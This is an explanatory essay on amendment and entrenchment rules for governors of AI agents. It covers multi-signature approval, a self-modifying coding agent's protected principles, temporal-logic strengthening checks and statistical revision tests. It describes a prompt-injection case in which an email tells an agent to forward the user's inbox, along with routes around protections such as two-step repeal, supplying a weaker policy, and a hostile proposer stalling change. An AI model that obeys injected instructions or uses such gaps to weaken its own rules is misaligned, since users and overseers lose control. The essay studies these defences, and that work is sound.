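By 1951 the voters still protected were mainly people the law classed as Coloured (of mixed descent). *The Senate Farce*, an article from 1959, puts their number at about 40,000. The National Party government passed a law to move them to a separate roll, using the ordinary procedure in which the two houses sit separately. According to liberalism.co.za's *Constitutional Crisis (1951-1955)*, the country's highest court unanimously struck down the law in March 1952 because Parliament had not held the required joint sitting.

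The government then turned to the Senate. Hansard (1909), the record of debates in the British Parliament, shows that section 152 let the South African Parliament alter any part of the Act, subject to certain restrictions. By the 1950s these restrictions did not cover the Senate's size or how its members were chosen, and in 1955 Parliament changed both by ordinary majorities.

| | Before the change | After the change |
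|---|---|---|
| members of the lower house | 159 | 159 |
| members of the Senate | 48 | 89 |
| votes needed for two-thirds | 138 | 166 |
| government votes, lower house and Senate | 94 + 30 = 124 | 94 + 77 = 171 |

The government had been 14 votes short and now had five to spare. South African History Online's *18 May 1956* records that Parliament then re-enacted the law and removed Coloured voters from the common roll. The highest court upheld the change with one dissent. The majority held that each law had followed the procedure that applied to it. The dissenting judge, Oliver Schreiner, considered the two laws together and argued that a Senate created to supply the missing votes did not count as a house of Parliament under the protected procedure.

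If section 152 had also covered the composition of the Senate, the government would have needed 138 votes in the old Parliament to enlarge the Senate. The amendment rule for an AI system should likewise cover the list of approvers, and the current approvers should decide on any change to it. Otherwise, an administrator who may add keyholders can add three and have them sign a weaker refund rule, which would meet a three-signature requirement with valid signatures.

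This protection has limits too, because a rule-writer can entrench the formal list of approvers but not everything that influences who is on it. Electoral law also affects who sits in Parliament, and a company's management can replace keyholders who are its employees.

### How many approvals to require

The number of approvals determines how hard it is to pass both bad and good changes. Suppose five people hold keys and any k of them can approve a change. Each is compromised with probability 0.05, through theft, bribery or deception, and unavailable with probability 0.1. The failures are independent, compromised keyholders approve a bad change, and honest ones never do. The probabilities are:

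P(bad change passes) = the sum over i = k, …, 5 of C(5, i) · 0.05ⁱ · 0.95⁵⁻ⁱ

P(needed change is blocked) = the sum over j = 6 − k, …, 5 of C(5, j) · 0.1ʲ · 0.9⁵⁻ʲ

C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of five. The second sum starts at 6 − k because fewer than k people remain once 6 − k are unavailable. The last column of the table adds a 1 per cent chance of an event that compromises all five keyholders at once.

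| Approvals required (k) | Bad change passes | Needed change is blocked | Bad change passes, with the shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.00001 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.0005 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0086 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.081 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.41 | 0.010 |

The two starting probabilities are invented, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off. Requiring three approvals instead of one makes a bad change about 200 times less likely to pass, while the chance of blocking a needed change stays below 1 per cent. If all five must approve, a needed change is blocked about two times in five.

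Blocking also becomes more likely if compromised keyholders refuse to sign needed changes. Its probability rises from 0.0086 to about 0.024 with three required approvals, and from 0.41 to 0.54 with five.

Correlated failures remove most of the benefit of a high threshold. The keyholders might all store their keys with the same provider, or all trust the same message forged in their manager's name. With the 1 per cent shared risk, a bad change passes with a probability of at least 0.01 however many approvals the shop requires. If it requires five, that is about 32,000 times the probability under independent failures. Shared outages can also block needed changes. If there is a 1 per cent chance that nobody can sign, a needed change has at least that chance of being blocked, even if the shop requires only one approval. Giving the keyholders different employers, devices and sources of information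 may therefore help more than adding a sixth key.

A requirement of five also creates a risk when combined with self-entrenchment. If one person loses their key for good, the refund rule becomes permanent by accident. The other four cannot change it, and they cannot replace the fifth keyholder because changing the list also needs all five approvals.

### A constitution for agents in buildings

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes two levels of rules for buildings where agents from different vendors act for tenants, operators and the power grid. A verifier, a simplified physical model of the building, checks every command before it reaches the equipment.

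| Level | Example | Requirement for a change |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | temperatures stay between 21 and 26 °C | the affected parties consent and the system logs it |
| entrenched | no occupied room exceeds 28 °C | advance notice, consent from every class of party, and approval by a human |

Ghoroghi gives the example of a summer afternoon in an office building. The grid's agent asks for a 120 kW cut in demand, and the building operator's agent offers 150 kW by running the cooling at a higher temperature. The tenants' agent is allowed to raise the comfort limit by up to one degree for events that bring compensation, so it raises the limit to 27 °C. This amends an ordinary rule, and the system logs the amendment.

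The verifier predicts 27.5 °C in the top-floor rooms. Adding a one-degree margin for its own error gives 28.5 °C, which breaks the entrenched ceiling of 28 °C, so the command does not run. A second plan cools the building in advance and saves 120 kW. The verifier predicts 26.9 °C for this plan, or 27.9 °C with the margin, and accepts it. The exchange takes 47 seconds. The tenants' agent could bargain over the ordinary limit in that time, but no agreement among the agents present could lift the ceiling, which protects occupants who take no part in the bargaining.

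The example also shows how an entrenched rule can change while its text stays the same. The verifier re-estimates its error margin every week. With a margin of 0.4 degrees instead of one, the first plan would have stayed under the entrenched ceiling, at 27.9 °C, and only the ordinary comfort limit would have stopped it. Ghoroghi therefore wants the margin, the model version and the calibration dates open to inspection. Another entrenched rule caps power use at the limit in the building's connection agreement, so whoever renegotiates that agreement also changes the rule.

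The proposal includes a machine-readable version of the rules, which states the amendment procedures separately from the four entrenched rules. It does not specify how those procedures may be changed, so someone could repeal an entrenched rule in two steps, first changing the procedure for amending it and then repealing the rule itself. This gap is easy to fix in the text. The proposal is a research agenda with illustrative numbers, and nobody has yet tested it in a building.

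### Protected principles in a self-modifying agent

Ouroboros is a coding agent that rewrites its own software, and its amendment rules have been in use for months. Its written constitution has a protected core, principles 0 to 4, which the agent may not delete or demote (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, *Ouroboros*, 2026). These principles include the operator's authority to shut the agent down and a requirement that several language models review each change to the agent's software.

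The procedure for a change is as follows:

1. A program runs fixed checks and calculates a fingerprint of the proposed change.
2. A panel of language models reviews the change against the constitution and can block it.
3. The program calculates the fingerprint again. If the change no longer matches, the program aborts it, so nobody can alter the text during the review.

The amendment procedure partly applies to itself, since changing the review's limits requires a separate review of the plan. But how strong the protection is depends on the owner's settings. In "light" mode the agent cannot edit its own code, and in "advanced" mode it can edit ordinary code but not the files that govern it. In "pro" mode it can also edit protected files if the reviewers agree. Another setting controls whether an additional reviewer examines the change in the context of the whole code base.

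One copy of the agent, called Hope, ran for 161 days and made 1,085 changes to its own software. A review panel recently blocked 63.5 per cent of its attempted changes, but without an independent assessment of them, nobody can tell how many bad changes were approved or good ones blocked. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no case of the agent resisting a shutdown by its operator.

They also acknowledge that the reviewing models can share blind spots with the agent. This is the correlated failure from the keyholder example, and adding more reviewers of the same kind would do little to reduce it. Replacing a reviewing model also changes the approver, as in the Cape case. Razzhigaev and colleagues audit the choice of models as a configuration change, partly because a different model may refuse different things.

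### A correct signature on a forbidden change

The amendment rules described so far all make a change depend on approval, but an amendment rule can also forbid a change no matter who approves it. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) builds this distinction into a test for changes to an agent's stored state, which includes its memories, beliefs and rules. The test returns "valid", "invalid" or, if required evidence is missing, "indeterminate".

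They prove that an authentic, properly authorised request can still be invalid. The proof constructs a case:

1. The agent's policy marks a rule ψ as unchangeable.
2. The same policy authorises a certain person to submit amendments to the agent's rules.
3. This person signs a request to delete ψ, and the system records the request correctly.

The request passes the checks on the record's history and the signer's authority. It fails the check on the content of the change because the policy forbids deleting ψ, and one failed check invalidates the whole request. In temporal logic, this protection is written G ¬change(ψ). The formula has no term for approval, so no signature can authorize a change to ψ.

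The test applies the policy in force before the change, so a request cannot authorise itself by including a weaker policy. He and Yu prove that protected rules survive any number of valid changes if every policy along the way continues to protect them, but they state that this does not rule out gradual weakening. If the policy allows a first request to remove the protection from ψ, a later request can delete ψ. To prevent this, the policy has to protect its own list of unchangeable rules.

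He and Yu tested their program on 1,152 artificial records of changes, and it judged all of them correctly. A simpler program that checked only the history and authenticity of the records accepted 80 per cent of the 240 invalid changes in the main set. The same specification determined both the program's checks and the correct answers, so the perfect score shows that the program implements the specification, but not how it would perform on a deployed agent.

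The program also leaves out a step that the protection of ψ depends on. The full design looks up the policy in force before the change and confirms that nobody has altered it. The program accepts whatever policy the caller supplies, so a caller can get the deletion approved by supplying a policy that does not list ψ as unchangeable.

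## Which revisions may take effect: strengthening only, or a protected core with statistical tests

The amendment rules in the last section check who approves a change, or forbid changes to a rule altogether. A governor can also compare the content of the new rule with the old one. The simplest such check accepts a new rule only if it strengthens the old one.

### Checking that a new rule is stronger

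A new rule strengthens an old one if the old rule allows every trace that the new one allows. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) defines strengthening this way, as inclusion between sets of traces. A reworded rule that allows the same traces as the old one therefore also counts as a strengthening.

To test a proposal, the governor looks for a trace that obeys the new rule and breaks the old one. Such a trace would satisfy this formula:

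new ∧ ¬old

The new rule strengthens the old one exactly when no trace satisfies the new rule but violates the old one. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) uses the same test for finite traces. If a solver finds such a trace, the people approving the revision can read it as an example of what the revision would newly permit.

The table applies the test to the refund rule, G(refund → (¬logout S verified)). The term "signed" means that a manager has approved the refund.

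| Proposed rule | Trace that obeys it and breaks the old rule | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| G(refund → P verified) | verified, logout, refund | no |
| G(refund → P signed) | signed, refund | no |
| the old rule ∧ G(refund → P signed) | none | yes |
| G ¬refund | none | yes |
| false | none | yes |

The proposal to replace verification with a manager's signature is neither stronger nor weaker than the old rule. It forbids "verified, refund", which the old rule allows, but the governor rejects it because it also permits refunds without verification.

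The solver checks only the formulas, so a trace that can never occur in practice may make it reject a stricter rule. For example, it rejects G(refund → Y verified), which allows a refund only directly after a verification. It finds a trace in which the event after the verification is both a refund and a logout, and the new rule allows that refund while the old one forbids it. If the labelling function never gives an event both labels, the designer can add this as an assumption, G ¬(refund ∧ logout), and the proposal then passes. A false assumption could let a weaker rule through, so the assumptions need the same protection as the rules.

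The check can be slow. Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985 that satisfiability for LTL with F, G, X, U and S is PSPACE-complete, as *The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic* (2008) recounts. The test for enforceable LTL formulas in Section 4 is equally hard. For formulas with only G and F, the problem is NP-complete, according to *The Complexity of Clausal Fragments of LTL* (2013). A program can verify a proposed solution for these formulas quickly, but finding one may still take exponential time. The governor runs the check once per revision, not at every event, so a slow check is acceptable. If the solver runs out of time, a governor that fails closed rejects the revision.

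### Rules that are too strict

The rule "false" allows no trace, so it passes the strengthening-only check against any old rule. An enforcer with this rule would have to stop every run immediately. The rule G ¬refund also passes and would end all refunds. Someone who cannot weaken the refund rule could still use the revision process to shut down the service.

A stronger rule may also be impossible to keep. Replacing "shut within 3 steps" with "shut within 1 step" strengthens the rule, but no shield can guarantee the new one because the valve in Section 4 needs two steps to close. A system that can guarantee a rule whatever its environment does can also guarantee any weaker rule, but not necessarily a stronger one, so the governor would have to solve the shield's game again for each new rule. This check would reject "false" and the one-step deadline, but not G ¬refund, because the agent can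 always decline to issue a refund.

The designer can exclude G ¬refund by listing traces that every version must allow, such as "verified, refund". *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) describes a similar test for policies that control company agents. Before a new policy goes live, operators can run stored cases through it and see which ones it would newly allow, deny or send for review.

The governor also can't undo a strengthening. Each accepted rule becomes the standard for the next one, so the set of allowed traces can only shrink. Suppose a shop shortens its deadline for answering customers from ten steps to five during a quiet month. When business picks up, the governor will reject a return to ten steps. A one-step deadline entered by mistake would also be permanent.

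### Automatic strengthening, approval for the rest

A less rigid governor automatically applies revisions that strengthen the rules and submits all others for approval. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) recommends the same division for human administrators, who may restrict agents immediately but need two signatures to grant them new permissions.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents such a governor for language-model agents. A Progent policy lists the tool calls that an agent may make, with conditions on their arguments, and blocks all others. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose an update after a tool returns a result. The solver Z3 then checks whether the new policy permits any call that the old one did not. If it does, the update needs approval, no matter how many other permissions it removes.

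In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an e-mail from Alice.

| What the agent learns | Proposed update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the e-mail asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack | permit three more tools | needs approval |
| the user's Slack name is "alice" | permit Slack messages only to "alice" | takes effect at once |
| a message contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox | permit sending e-mail | needs approval |

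Even if the model that writes the policy followed the attacker's instruction, the solver would still classify the update as an expansion, and the approver could refuse it. A governor that refused all expansions would also have blocked the legitimate summary.

On AgentDojo, the set of attacks from Section 3, only 6 per cent of the updates were expansions. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on an agent running GPT-4o from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. But in this test Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so the strengthening check blocked no updates and the improvement came from the policies that the model wrote. The first policy, without any updates, lowered the rate to 2.5 per cent. When a careful reviewer examined the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

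Progent's policies have no temporal operators, so Z3 compares sets of single calls instead of sets of traces. Progent also supports generic policies, which stay fixed for all tasks. No update can permit a call that a generic policy forbids.

A designer can protect part of a temporal rule in the same way, by writing the rule as a conjunction:

rule = core ∧ adaptive part

The conjunction allows only traces that the core allows, whatever the adaptive part is. Every version is therefore at least as strong as the core, and the governor needs no solver to check this. Suppose the core is the refund rule, and the adaptive part requires a manager's signature for refunds above €200. The shop can later raise this limit to €500 and lower it again. Raising it weakens the current version, but the core still applies. Unlike the strengthening check, a protected core thus lets the shop loosen what it has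 added, though an adaptive part of "false" would still block everything.

### A protected core for rules about responses

Lanotte develops this idea for rules that require a response within a time window in at least a certain share of cases:

A ⇒_{λ,[a,b]} B

This means that when A happens, B follows between a and b time units later with a probability of at least λ. A ward might require a documented intervention within eight minutes for at least 90 per cent of alerts about low blood oxygen. A single late intervention does not break such a rule, and no finite log can prove that the true probability is too low, so the governor has to rely on statistics.

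A specification in this system has seven parts:

ψ = (T_core, T_adapt, R_core, R_adapt, λ, a, b)

The trigger A is T_core ∨ T_adapt, and the response B is R_core ∧ R_adapt. In the ward, T_core could cover alerts the clinical protocol classifies as critical, and T_adapt could cover the others. R_core could be a documented intervention, and R_adapt could be an additional requirement such as a second reading.

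The trigger uses "or" so that a critical alert always requires a response, whatever T_adapt contains. With "and", a revision could set T_adapt to "false", and no alert would require a response. The response uses "and" so that success always requires a documented intervention. With "or", a revision could set R_adapt to "true", and doing nothing would count as a response.

The designer also fixes the permitted combinations of λ, a and b. They could, for example, permit a longer window only together with a higher success rate. A revision is admissible if it meets four conditions:

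- It leaves T_core and R_core unchanged.
- It changes at most one of T_adapt and R_adapt.
- Its values for λ, a and b are a permitted combination.
- It changes at least one adaptive part or one of these values.

None of these conditions requires a strengthening, so a revision may lengthen the window and a later one may shorten it again.

Lanotte proves that any number of admissible revisions preserves the core. Every protected trigger still creates an obligation, every successful response still includes R_core, and λ, a and b remain a permitted combination. The proof is by induction. Each revision copies the core unchanged, the "or" keeps the protected triggers in force, and the "and" keeps R_core as part of every successful response. The result holds with certainty, even if the program that proposes revisions is faulty or hostile.

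But the result covers only what the rule requires and doesn't guarantee that anyone responds. The designer also sets the limits of change. If the permitted combinations include an eight-hour window, an admissible revision can give the ward eight hours to respond to a critical alert.

### Obligations that are open when the rule changes

Suppose an alert sounds at 12:00 under a rule that allows eight minutes for a response. At 12:04 the governor activates a version that allows three, and a nurse responds at 12:06. In Lanotte's system the response is on time, because an obligation stays under the version that was active when it began.

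The alternative is to apply whichever version is active when the outcome becomes final, but this has a problem. Suppose the old version requires v exactly one time unit after u, and the new version requires w instead. At time 0, u happens. At time 1, v happens but w does not. The outcome becomes final at time 2.

| Governor's action at time 1 | Outcome under the version at the start | Outcome under the version at the end |
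|---|---|---|
| keeps the old version | success | success |
| activates the new version | success | failure |

Both rows have the same events, but under the alternative the outcome depends on the governor's action. A rule's success rate would then partly reflect the timing of revisions, so nobody could use it to judge the rule by itself. Lengthening the window could also make a response count as a success when it would otherwise have been late.

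If obligations keep their original version, later revisions cannot affect their outcomes, but the monitor has to keep running each old version until its last obligation is settled.

*Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) handles open obligations differently. Its example is a set of body sensors. When a central unit requests data, the thermometer has to reply within two seconds, and then the pulse sensor has to reply within two seconds. An automaton keeps track of which reply is due.

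The system places a rule change in the same queue as the incoming events, so the monitor processes all earlier events under the old rule. The system then alters the monitor's automaton and keeps its current state. If a user adds a glucose sensor after the thermometer has replied, the monitor still has a record of that reply, whereas a restarted monitor would wait for it again. On a small Arduino computer, changing the automaton was more than five times faster than replacing it.

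This method applies the new rule to requests that are already open, so a shorter deadline can cause an immediate violation. Whether open requests should follow the new rule depends on the change. If someone removes the thermometer while its reply is due, Carwehl and colleagues' monitor moves on to the next sensor. Under the original rule, the request would fail because the reply can no longer come. But with a shorter deadline, it seems unfair to count a reply as late under a limit that did not exist when the request was made.

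A designer can also write a separate rule for the changeover from the old specification to the new one. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021), a paper on drones, calls this rule a transition requirement. One such requirement is that the drone must always be controlled to achieve one specification or the other.

The refund rule creates no open obligations, because the monitor can check each refund immediately. But the bit the monitor stores may not be enough for a new version of the rule. If the shop starts to require a verification from the last 15 minutes, the new monitor needs the time of verification, which the bit does not record. The new monitor must find that time in the log or treat the customer as unverified.

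### How a good average can hide a failing core

A revision can preserve the core and have a high success rate while every protected obligation fails. If w is the share of triggers that are protected, the overall success rate is:

p = w · p_core + (1 − w) · p_other

Suppose 1 per cent of alerts are critical and nobody responds to any of them, while staff respond to all the others on time. Then the overall rate is p = 0.01 · 0 + 0.99 · 1 = 0.99, well above a required rate of 90 per cent. Lanotte calls this masked core failure. A program that looks for the revision with the best overall rate can cause it, even without a hostile proposer.

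If every response outside the protected core succeeds, the overall success rate exceeds λ whenever p_core is above 1 − (1 − λ)/w. With λ = 0.9 and 20 per cent of triggers protected, any protected success rate above 50 per cent is enough. If fewer than 10 per cent are protected, the overall rate exceeds λ even when every protected response fails.

### Two tests and an error budget

The governor therefore tests the overall success rate and the success rate on protected triggers separately. It goes through the following steps at each event:

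1. It records the obligations whose outcomes are now final, each under its original version.
2. If a candidate revision is on trial, the governor adds the candidate's new outcomes to the evidence. The old version stays in force during the trial.
3. If the candidate passes both tests, it takes effect from the next event.
4. If no candidate has been on trial since the last revision and the success rate has recently dropped, the governor asks for proposals. It discards the inadmissible ones and selects at most one for a trial.

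Only obligations that begin after the candidate is selected count as evidence. The proposer may have chosen the candidate because it happened to do well on earlier data, so those data could make it look better than it is.

For each test, the governor calculates a lower confidence bound, which is a cautious estimate of the success rate:

L = p̂ − √(ln(1/δ_q) / (2q)), with δ_q = 6δ/(π²q²)

Here q is the number of completed obligations, p̂ is the share that succeeded, and δ is the error probability allowed for the test. If the result is negative, the governor uses zero. It recalculates L after every new outcome, so a poor candidate gets many chances to pass by luck. The formula for δ_q spreads δ over these chances. The values of δ_q add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6.

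Suppose 97 per cent of responses succeed and δ is 0.0125. After 1,000 outcomes, L is 0.873, so the candidate does not yet pass a threshold of 0.9. After 5,000 outcomes, L is 0.923 and the candidate passes.

The candidate takes effect only if both conditions hold:

- L for all outcomes is at least λ, the success rate that the candidate itself promises.
- L for protected triggers is at least λ_core, a threshold that the designer has fixed.

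The bound is based on an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It applies to the average success probability of the outcomes in the sample, and it holds even if the outcomes are dependent or the probability changes from one outcome to the next.

Each revision adds another chance of error, so the governor also has a lifetime error budget. With a budget of 5 per cent, it can allow an error probability of 2.5 per cent for the first revision and 1.25 per cent for the second, halving it each time. It splits each amount between the two tests. Lanotte proves that the governor then has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever activating a revision whose tested outcomes fall short of either threshold, whatever method the proposer uses.

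These tests cannot certify a rule that must never fail. With λ = 1, the governor would need L to reach 1, but the calculation of L always subtracts a positive amount from the observed rate. A rule such as "no refund without verification" instead needs an enforcer and a fixed temporal-logic formula.

### The cost of testing rare cases

Separate tests need much more data when protected triggers are rare. For the first revision under the 5 per cent budget, the protected test has δ = 0.0125. Even if every response succeeds, L reaches 0.9 only after 928 protected outcomes. If 1 per cent of triggers are protected, the governor must observe about 928/0.01 = 92,800 triggers, which would take about 15 months on a ward with 200 alerts a day.

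Halving the protected share doubles the wait. The shrinking error budget has less effect, because the formula uses only its logarithm. The tenth revision would need about 1,270 protected outcomes instead of 928. The designer could shorten the wait by adding common alerts to the core, but Lanotte advises against choosing the core for this purpose. The core should cover the situations in which a failure is dangerous.

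A sharper statistical test would also reduce the number of outcomes needed to accept a candidate. In a simulation with independent outcomes and a true success rate of 98 per cent, the Hoeffding bound needed a median of 1,461 outcomes, while an exact test needed 240. The exact test assumes that outcomes are independent and have a constant success probability. This may not hold on a ward, where one staff shortage can delay many responses at once.

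### Experiments with simulated revisions

The same simulation shows why the governor has to correct for repeated testing. Each candidate had to reach a success rate of 90 per cent, and the table gives the number accepted in 1,000 runs.

| True success rate | No test | Repeated test without correction | Exact test with correction | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89.0% | 1,000 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
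| 89.9% | 1,000 | 190 | 0 | 0 |
| 98.0% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the next experiment, all protected responses failed and all others succeeded, so a high overall success rate masked the core failures. The proposer was a statistical model that Lanotte trained on 4,000 artificial tasks and then left unchanged, with data on overall success but not on protected triggers. With 1, 3 or 5 per cent of triggers protected, a governor that tested only the overall rate accepted the failing revision in all 200 runs. With 7 per cent protected, it did so in 167 of 200 runs, because the overall rate of 93 per cent was closer to the threshold and some runs ended before the test had enough data. A governor with both tests never accepted the revision.

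That last result was certain in advance, because L stays at zero when every protected response fails. A harder test varied the success rate on protected triggers, which made up 20 per cent of all triggers. Both thresholds were 90 per cent, and each rate had 100 runs.

| Success rate on protected triggers | Accepted with the overall test only | Accepted with both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
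| 80% | 100 | 0 |
| 88% | 100 | 0 |
| 92% | 100 | 0 |
| 95% | 100 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 100 |

At rates of 80 and 88 per cent, the second test correctly blocked revisions that the overall test allowed. At 92 per cent, it also blocked a revision that met the requirement. With an error allowance of 0.0125, the bound needs about 32,000 protected outcomes to confirm a rate this close to the threshold, and each run contained only about 10,000.

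In a third experiment, the governor handled a series of revisions while the success rate on protected triggers fell in stages from 99 to 55 per cent. With only the overall test, it activated at least one revision while the protected rate was below the threshold in 27 of 100 simulated histories. With both tests, it did so in none of the 100, though the true rate could still be 3 or 4 per cent. It also made fewer revisions with both tests, 2.68 per history instead of 4.82.

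The last experiment simulated the hospital ward with 30,000 alerts, of which about 10 per cent were critical. The proposer suggested extending the response window from 3 time units to 8. With the longer window, the success rate was 0.953 overall but only 0.608 for critical alerts. The governor accepted this revision after 3,321 alerts when it used only the overall test, but never accepted it when it used both tests. Another proposal would have removed the intervention from the required response, and the governor rejected it as inadmissible before any statistical testing.

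Running the old rule, the candidate and the tests together took about three times as long as running the old rule alone, but still less than a millionth of a second per event. For a ward, the wait for evidence therefore matters far more than the computing time.

By rejecting the revision, the governor only prevented the hospital from adopting a rule that would have made the problem look smaller. The old window was shorter, so at least as many critical responses counted as late under the old rule as would have under the revision. The rejection did not make the ward safer, and someone still had to find out why staff were slow to respond to critical alerts.

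### Limits of the tests

All of these data are artificial. Lanotte chose the probabilities in the ward example instead of estimating them from patient records. The proposer was a small model that ranked ready-made candidates. The theorems would also apply to a language model that writes its own revisions, but the experiments do not show how often such a model would propose useful ones.

Both tests measure how often the ward meets the new rule, not whether the rule is safe, so they favour lax rules. If staff respond to 70 per cent of critical alerts within three minutes and 97 per cent within eight, a rule with an eight-minute window can pass both tests while one with a three-minute window fails. A revision can therefore pass because it lowers the standard to match poor practice. Only the designer's choice of protected core and permitted windows prevents this.

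Choosing T_core and R_core is difficult. If the designer leaves T_core empty, the governor runs no separate test for protected triggers. If R_core contains more than safety requires, no revision can relax the excess.

The tests also guarantee nothing about what happens after the revision takes effect. Two wards could produce identical data throughout the trial and then diverge the next day, when one loses half its night staff, and no analysis of the trial data could tell them apart. Applying the result to later alerts assumes that conditions stay the same, but the proposer may have suggested the revision because conditions were changing.

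Finally, a single candidate can block all further change. The governor tries only one candidate for each active version, and the trial has no time limit. If the candidate never passes, the old rule stays in force and the governor considers no other proposal. A hostile proposer could cause this by submitting an admissible revision that is bound to fail.

The designer could allow several attempts by dividing the error budget among them. With ten attempts, the minimum number of protected outcomes in the earlier example would rise only from 928 to 1,056. But the governor would also need a time limit after which it abandons a candidate. If the limit is too short, the governor will discard sound revisions, such as the one with a 92 per cent success rate on protected triggers.

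## When a protected rule is wrong: the costs of fixing rules in place and of letting them change

The governors in the last section sometimes reject sound revisions. The harm depends on how often a protected rule is wrong and whether anyone can still correct it.

### A rule that forbids too much

Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, describe a radiation therapy machine similar to the Therac-25, which gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The machine has an electron mode and an X-ray mode. In X-ray mode the beam is so strong that it has to pass through a spreader, which weakens it. The safety rule is:

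G(XrayMode → SpreaderIn)

This rule applies even when the beam is off. When an operator switches from X-ray to electron mode, the spreader may move out shortly before the mode change is complete. That is harmless as long as the beam does not fire, but it breaks the rule. An enforcer might therefore have to forbid mode switching altogether. A weaker rule forbids only the dangerous combination:

G(XrayMode ∧ Fired → SpreaderIn)

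Zhang and colleagues' tool, ATLAS, can find this rule from examples. The user supplies acceptable and unsafe traces and specifies the form the rule must take. Here, ATLAS may add conditions to the left of the arrow or alternatives to the right, both of which can only weaken the rule. A solver looks for the smallest formula of this form that every acceptable trace satisfies and every unsafe trace violates.

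With only three terms, a person can do the same by hand, because the old rule forbids just two kinds of moment:

| Moment | Example trace | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray mode, spreader out, beam off | an acceptable mode switch | allows it |
| X-ray mode, spreader out, beam on | an overdose | forbids it |

When rules can use more terms, several rules may fit the same examples. Suppose the log also records the time of day, the acceptable switch happened by day, and the overdose happened at night. Then G(XrayMode ∧ Night → SpreaderIn) fits both traces and is just as short, but it would permit an overdose by day. Someone who understands the machine has to notice this and add another unsafe trace.

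ATLAS solved 53 of 78 abstract weakening problems within three minutes each, while two older tools solved 30 and 11. Zhang and colleagues generated these problems from two patterns with known answers, so the test measures how well the tools search, but not whether users can supply the right examples.

The stricter rule did have one advantage, because a spreader still in place would limit the dose if the beam fired by accident during a mode switch. Under the weaker rule, the patient's safety depends entirely on the control that prevents firing. A hospital may accept this in order to switch modes, but a governor that allows rules only to be strengthened would always block the change to the weaker rule.

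### When the assumptions fail

A rule can also become wrong because the environment changes. GR(1) ("generalised reactivity of rank 1") is a restricted form of LTL specification that separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees by the system. A GR(1) specification is realisable if some controller can keep the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold. If an assumption fails during a run, the controller may do anything, as may the shields in Section 4 when the environment behaves in a way their model doesn't allow.

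*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* presents a way to revise a GR(1) specification after a failure. The new assumptions must be weaker than the old ones and allow the observed trace. The new guarantees may be weaker but not stronger, and the whole specification must be realisable.

Deleting every assumption and guarantee would meet these conditions, so the paper also ranks the candidates. Those with stronger guarantees rank higher, and ties go to those with stronger assumptions. Weakening an assumption more than the observation requires may make it impossible to accommodate the next unexpected observation without giving up a guarantee.

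Sometimes weakening an assumption is enough. In one example, two devices share a data channel, and a controller must eventually grant every request, but never while the channel is locked. The designer assumed that nobody would ever lock the channel. When a lock occurred, an earlier repair method deleted the rule against granting access during a lock. Weakening the assumption to say that every lock eventually ends preserves all the guarantees.

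A mine pump presents a harder case. One guarantee requires the pump to run whenever the water is high, and another requires it to stop whenever there is a dangerous level of methane, because the pump could cause an explosion. The designer assumed that the two conditions never occur together, but then they do. Deleting one guarantee produces a controller that always runs the pump or never runs it. A more careful repair adds an exception to one of them, for example G(highwater ∧ ¬methane → pump). This leaves two candidates:

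| Guarantee kept in full | High water only | Methane only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| high water → pump on | on | off | on, with a risk of explosion |
| methane → pump off | on | off | off, and the water may keep rising |

Neither candidate is weaker than the other, because each forbids what the other requires when both conditions hold. There is therefore no logical basis for choosing between them. The paper concludes that a program should keep both and let someone who knows the mine choose. That person would probably consider an explosion worse than high water.

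The paper's search program examined more than 4,500 candidate specifications for the pump and merged the best into one, which according to the paper keeps both original guarantees. Those guarantees contradict each other when high water and methane occur together, so the merged specification can be realisable only if its assumptions still let the controller avoid that situation. An engineer would have to check whether this is true of the mine. The search is too slow to run during operation, so the paper recommends preparing revisions in advance.

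### The case for making a rule hard to change

A rule causes little trouble until someone wants to do what it forbids. People ask to relax it when it blocks something, such as a refund for an angry customer. At that moment the drawback of obeying is obvious, while the harm that the rule prevents is only a possibility. In South Africa, the two-thirds requirement became an obstacle only when a government wanted to remove the protected right and lacked the votes.

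Whether it is better to let someone lift a rule in individual cases depends on how often that person is wrong. Suppose the refund rule blocks 100 payments, of which 90 are improper and 10 are legitimate. A manager who may lift the rule misjudges a fixed share of both kinds. The numbers are invented:

| | Rule always applies | Manager wrong in 20% of cases | Manager wrong in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
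| legitimate payments blocked | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| improper payments made | 0 | 18 | 4.5 |
| total mistakes | 10 | 20 | 5 |

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the manager does better than the fixed rule when the manager's error rate is below 10 per cent. If an improper payment costs ten times as much as a blocked legitimate one, that error rate has to be below about 1.1 per cent. Pressure is likely to raise the manager's error rate, which is a reason to decide in advance.

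Critics of entrenchment can answer that pressure to change a rule also exposes mistakes in it. Radiographers who cannot switch modes will rightly complain that the rule gets in their way. The best reply is to separate decisions about a single case from decisions about the rule. The manager can't lift the rule for the customer at the desk but can propose a revision for other people to consider later.

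A stable rule also saves work. If the software doesn't change either, engineers can prove once that it follows the rule, and others can rely on that proof for years. But its assumptions can still fail while the rule's wording stays the same, as they did in the mine, so somebody has to keep checking them.

### The case for keeping a rule open to change

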